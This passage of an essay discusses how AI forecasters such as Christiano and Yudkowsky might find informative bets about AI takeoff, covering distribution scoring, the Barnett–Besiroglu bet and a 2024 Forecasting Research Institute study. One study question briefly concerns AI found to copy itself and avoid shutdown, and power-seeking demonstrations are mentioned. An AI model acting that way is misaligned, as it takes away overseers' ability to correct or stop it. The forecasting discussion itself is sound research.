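Suppose two people forecast how much a product's revenue will grow next year. Both think revenue is about as likely as not to double, but one is much surer of how much it will grow.

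| Growth in revenue | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast | Credit if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 5% | 20% | Wide gains 2.0 bits |
| Up to 1.5-fold | 15% | 20% | Wide gains 0.4 bits |
| 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold | 60% | 20% | Narrow gains 1.6 bits |
| 2.5-fold to 5-fold | 15% | 20% | Wide gains 0.4 bits |
| More than 5-fold | 5% | 20% | Wide gains 2.0 bits |

The two forecasters would learn nothing about who is better from a bet on whether revenue will double, because both give it about a 50% chance. They would learn much more by scoring the whole table. If the narrow odds are right, the forecaster who gave them can expect to gain 0.63 bits per question, and if the wide odds are right, the other forecaster can expect to gain 0.65. Either gain is more than ten times what Christiano or Yudkowsky could expect from the Olympiad bet. After ten independent questions, the better forecaster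 would be ahead by about 6 bits on average, which is equivalent to odds of more than 60 to 1.

A forecaster who spreads probability over many outcomes can bet without knowing which will happen, as long as they are honest about their uncertainty. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this when he conceded that his view must give business as usual at least slightly less probability than Christiano's did.

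The method has two weaknesses. A general boom or slump in AI would move many of the quantities together, so ten questions might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The wide forecaster also scores as well when a product fails as when it takes off, though a failure is not evidence for a sudden takeoff. If the two forecasters merge the first three rows and score only the difference between ordinary growth and a jump, the expected gain falls to about 0.2 bits per question, still several times that of the Olympiad bet.

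Barnett had suggested something similar in November 2021. He proposed that Yudkowsky write down a probability for each level AI might reach at the Olympiad by 2025, such as its rank among the contestants, and compare these probabilities with Christiano's. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely, and that they should learn to crawl first. But Barnett's proposal didn't require such a large disagreement about any single event, because two sets of odds can differ usefully without one.

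Writing out full distributions would also have tested Yudkowsky's first explanation. If his distributions for ordinary quantities had been as narrow as Christiano's, the two men would have known they agreed about the near future. Wider distributions would have given them dozens of bets.

### The practical obstacles

The table lists what stood in the way of the main candidates.

| Candidate | Main obstacle |
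|---|---|
| Revenue from coding assistants | No agreed measure of a jump |
| World growth of 10% in a year | Only Christiano could collect |
| Nvidia's shares against TSMC's | Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast |
| Romantic chatbots and self-driving cars | Vague terms and few numbers |
| A set of benchmarks | Both expected the trends to continue |
| Riemann hypothesis before 7% growth | Yudkowsky was unsure of his odds |
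| A tenfold gain from one idea | Nobody would publish the necessary data |

Working out exact terms took effort. Christiano spent an evening on old Olympiad problems for one forecast, and he wondered whether betting was a good use of time. Yudkowsky left one session saying he felt "burned and harried" from answering several people at once. But nobody took up Cotra's offer to help with the benchmarks, so the effort required was not the only obstacle to that bet.

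Yudkowsky was willing to bet in principle. He had made his bet with Caplan in 2017, and its terms took only a few lines, including a fallback in case the official price index became unreliable.

In April 2022, Barnett showed that one side could do most of the work of setting up a bet. He and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu publicly offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected AGI very soon. They listed seven events, including an Olympiad gold medal, a score above 90% on the MATH problems and a robot that could reliably handle the dishes. They bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. People accepted, and Barnett conceded well before the deadline.

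The offer worked because Barnett and Besiroglu named the events, the odds and the date themselves. They also listed seven events, so their opponents could win without knowing which two would happen. But the bet was about how soon AI would reach certain abilities, and people's near-term forecasts differ much more on that than on how suddenly AI's effects will follow.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

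In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a larger attempt to find informative short-term questions about AI. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants, who were experts in the subject, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't.

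One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between the groups by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

A short calculation shows why such questions are hard to find. Suppose Anna gives a short-term event probability *p* and Ben gives it *q*. Anna's long-term belief will be *a*₁ if the event happens and *a*₀ if it doesn't. By her own odds, she expects no change on average, because her present belief already allows for both outcomes. By Ben's odds, he can expect her belief to move by

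(*q* − *p*) × (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

A question is therefore useful only if Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the event and the event matters to their long-term views. If they disagree only slightly, or the event matters little to those views, the question is of little use.

The Olympiad bet does poorly by this measure. Yudkowsky's odds of a gold were 8 percentage points higher than Christiano's. Christiano would have put the probability of a sudden takeoff at 50% after a gold and about 28% without one, a difference of 22 points. By Yudkowsky's odds, the result could be expected to raise Christiano's probability by 0.08 × 22, or about 1.8 points. If Yudkowsky gave a sudden takeoff 95%, for example, that would close less than 3% of the gap between them, similar to what the institute found for one of its best questions.

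The study removed most of the practical obstacles. Participants had time and help, they all stated probabilities, and none had to survive a catastrophe to collect winnings. They could also summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Yet the best short-term questions explained little of the disagreement.

The remaining disagreement between the two groups resembles the rest of Christiano and Yudkowsky's difficulty in finding bets. The groups mostly wanted to know different things. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and sceptics from lethal new technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. They also started from different assumptions, as sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about how more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones. Christiano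 and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way over smooth technological progress and the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

The comparison is imperfect because the study was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not how suddenly, and both Christiano and Yudkowsky would have belonged in the concerned group. The institute also selected people who disagreed strongly about the long term, which makes it less surprising that events before 2030 could not reconcile them. In a companion report later in 2024, questions built from interviews with experts were more informative than popular ones from Metaculus, so better methods help somewhat.

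With an agreed procedure and a few more hours, Christiano and Yudkowsky could probably have recorded the Riemann bet and perhaps a dozen forecasts in which one of them gave a wide range and the other a narrow one. These would have made it much clearer which of them was better at predicting AI over the next few years. They would have provided less evidence about takeoff, because on Yudkowsky's view the years before a sudden takeoff can look almost exactly as Christiano expects.
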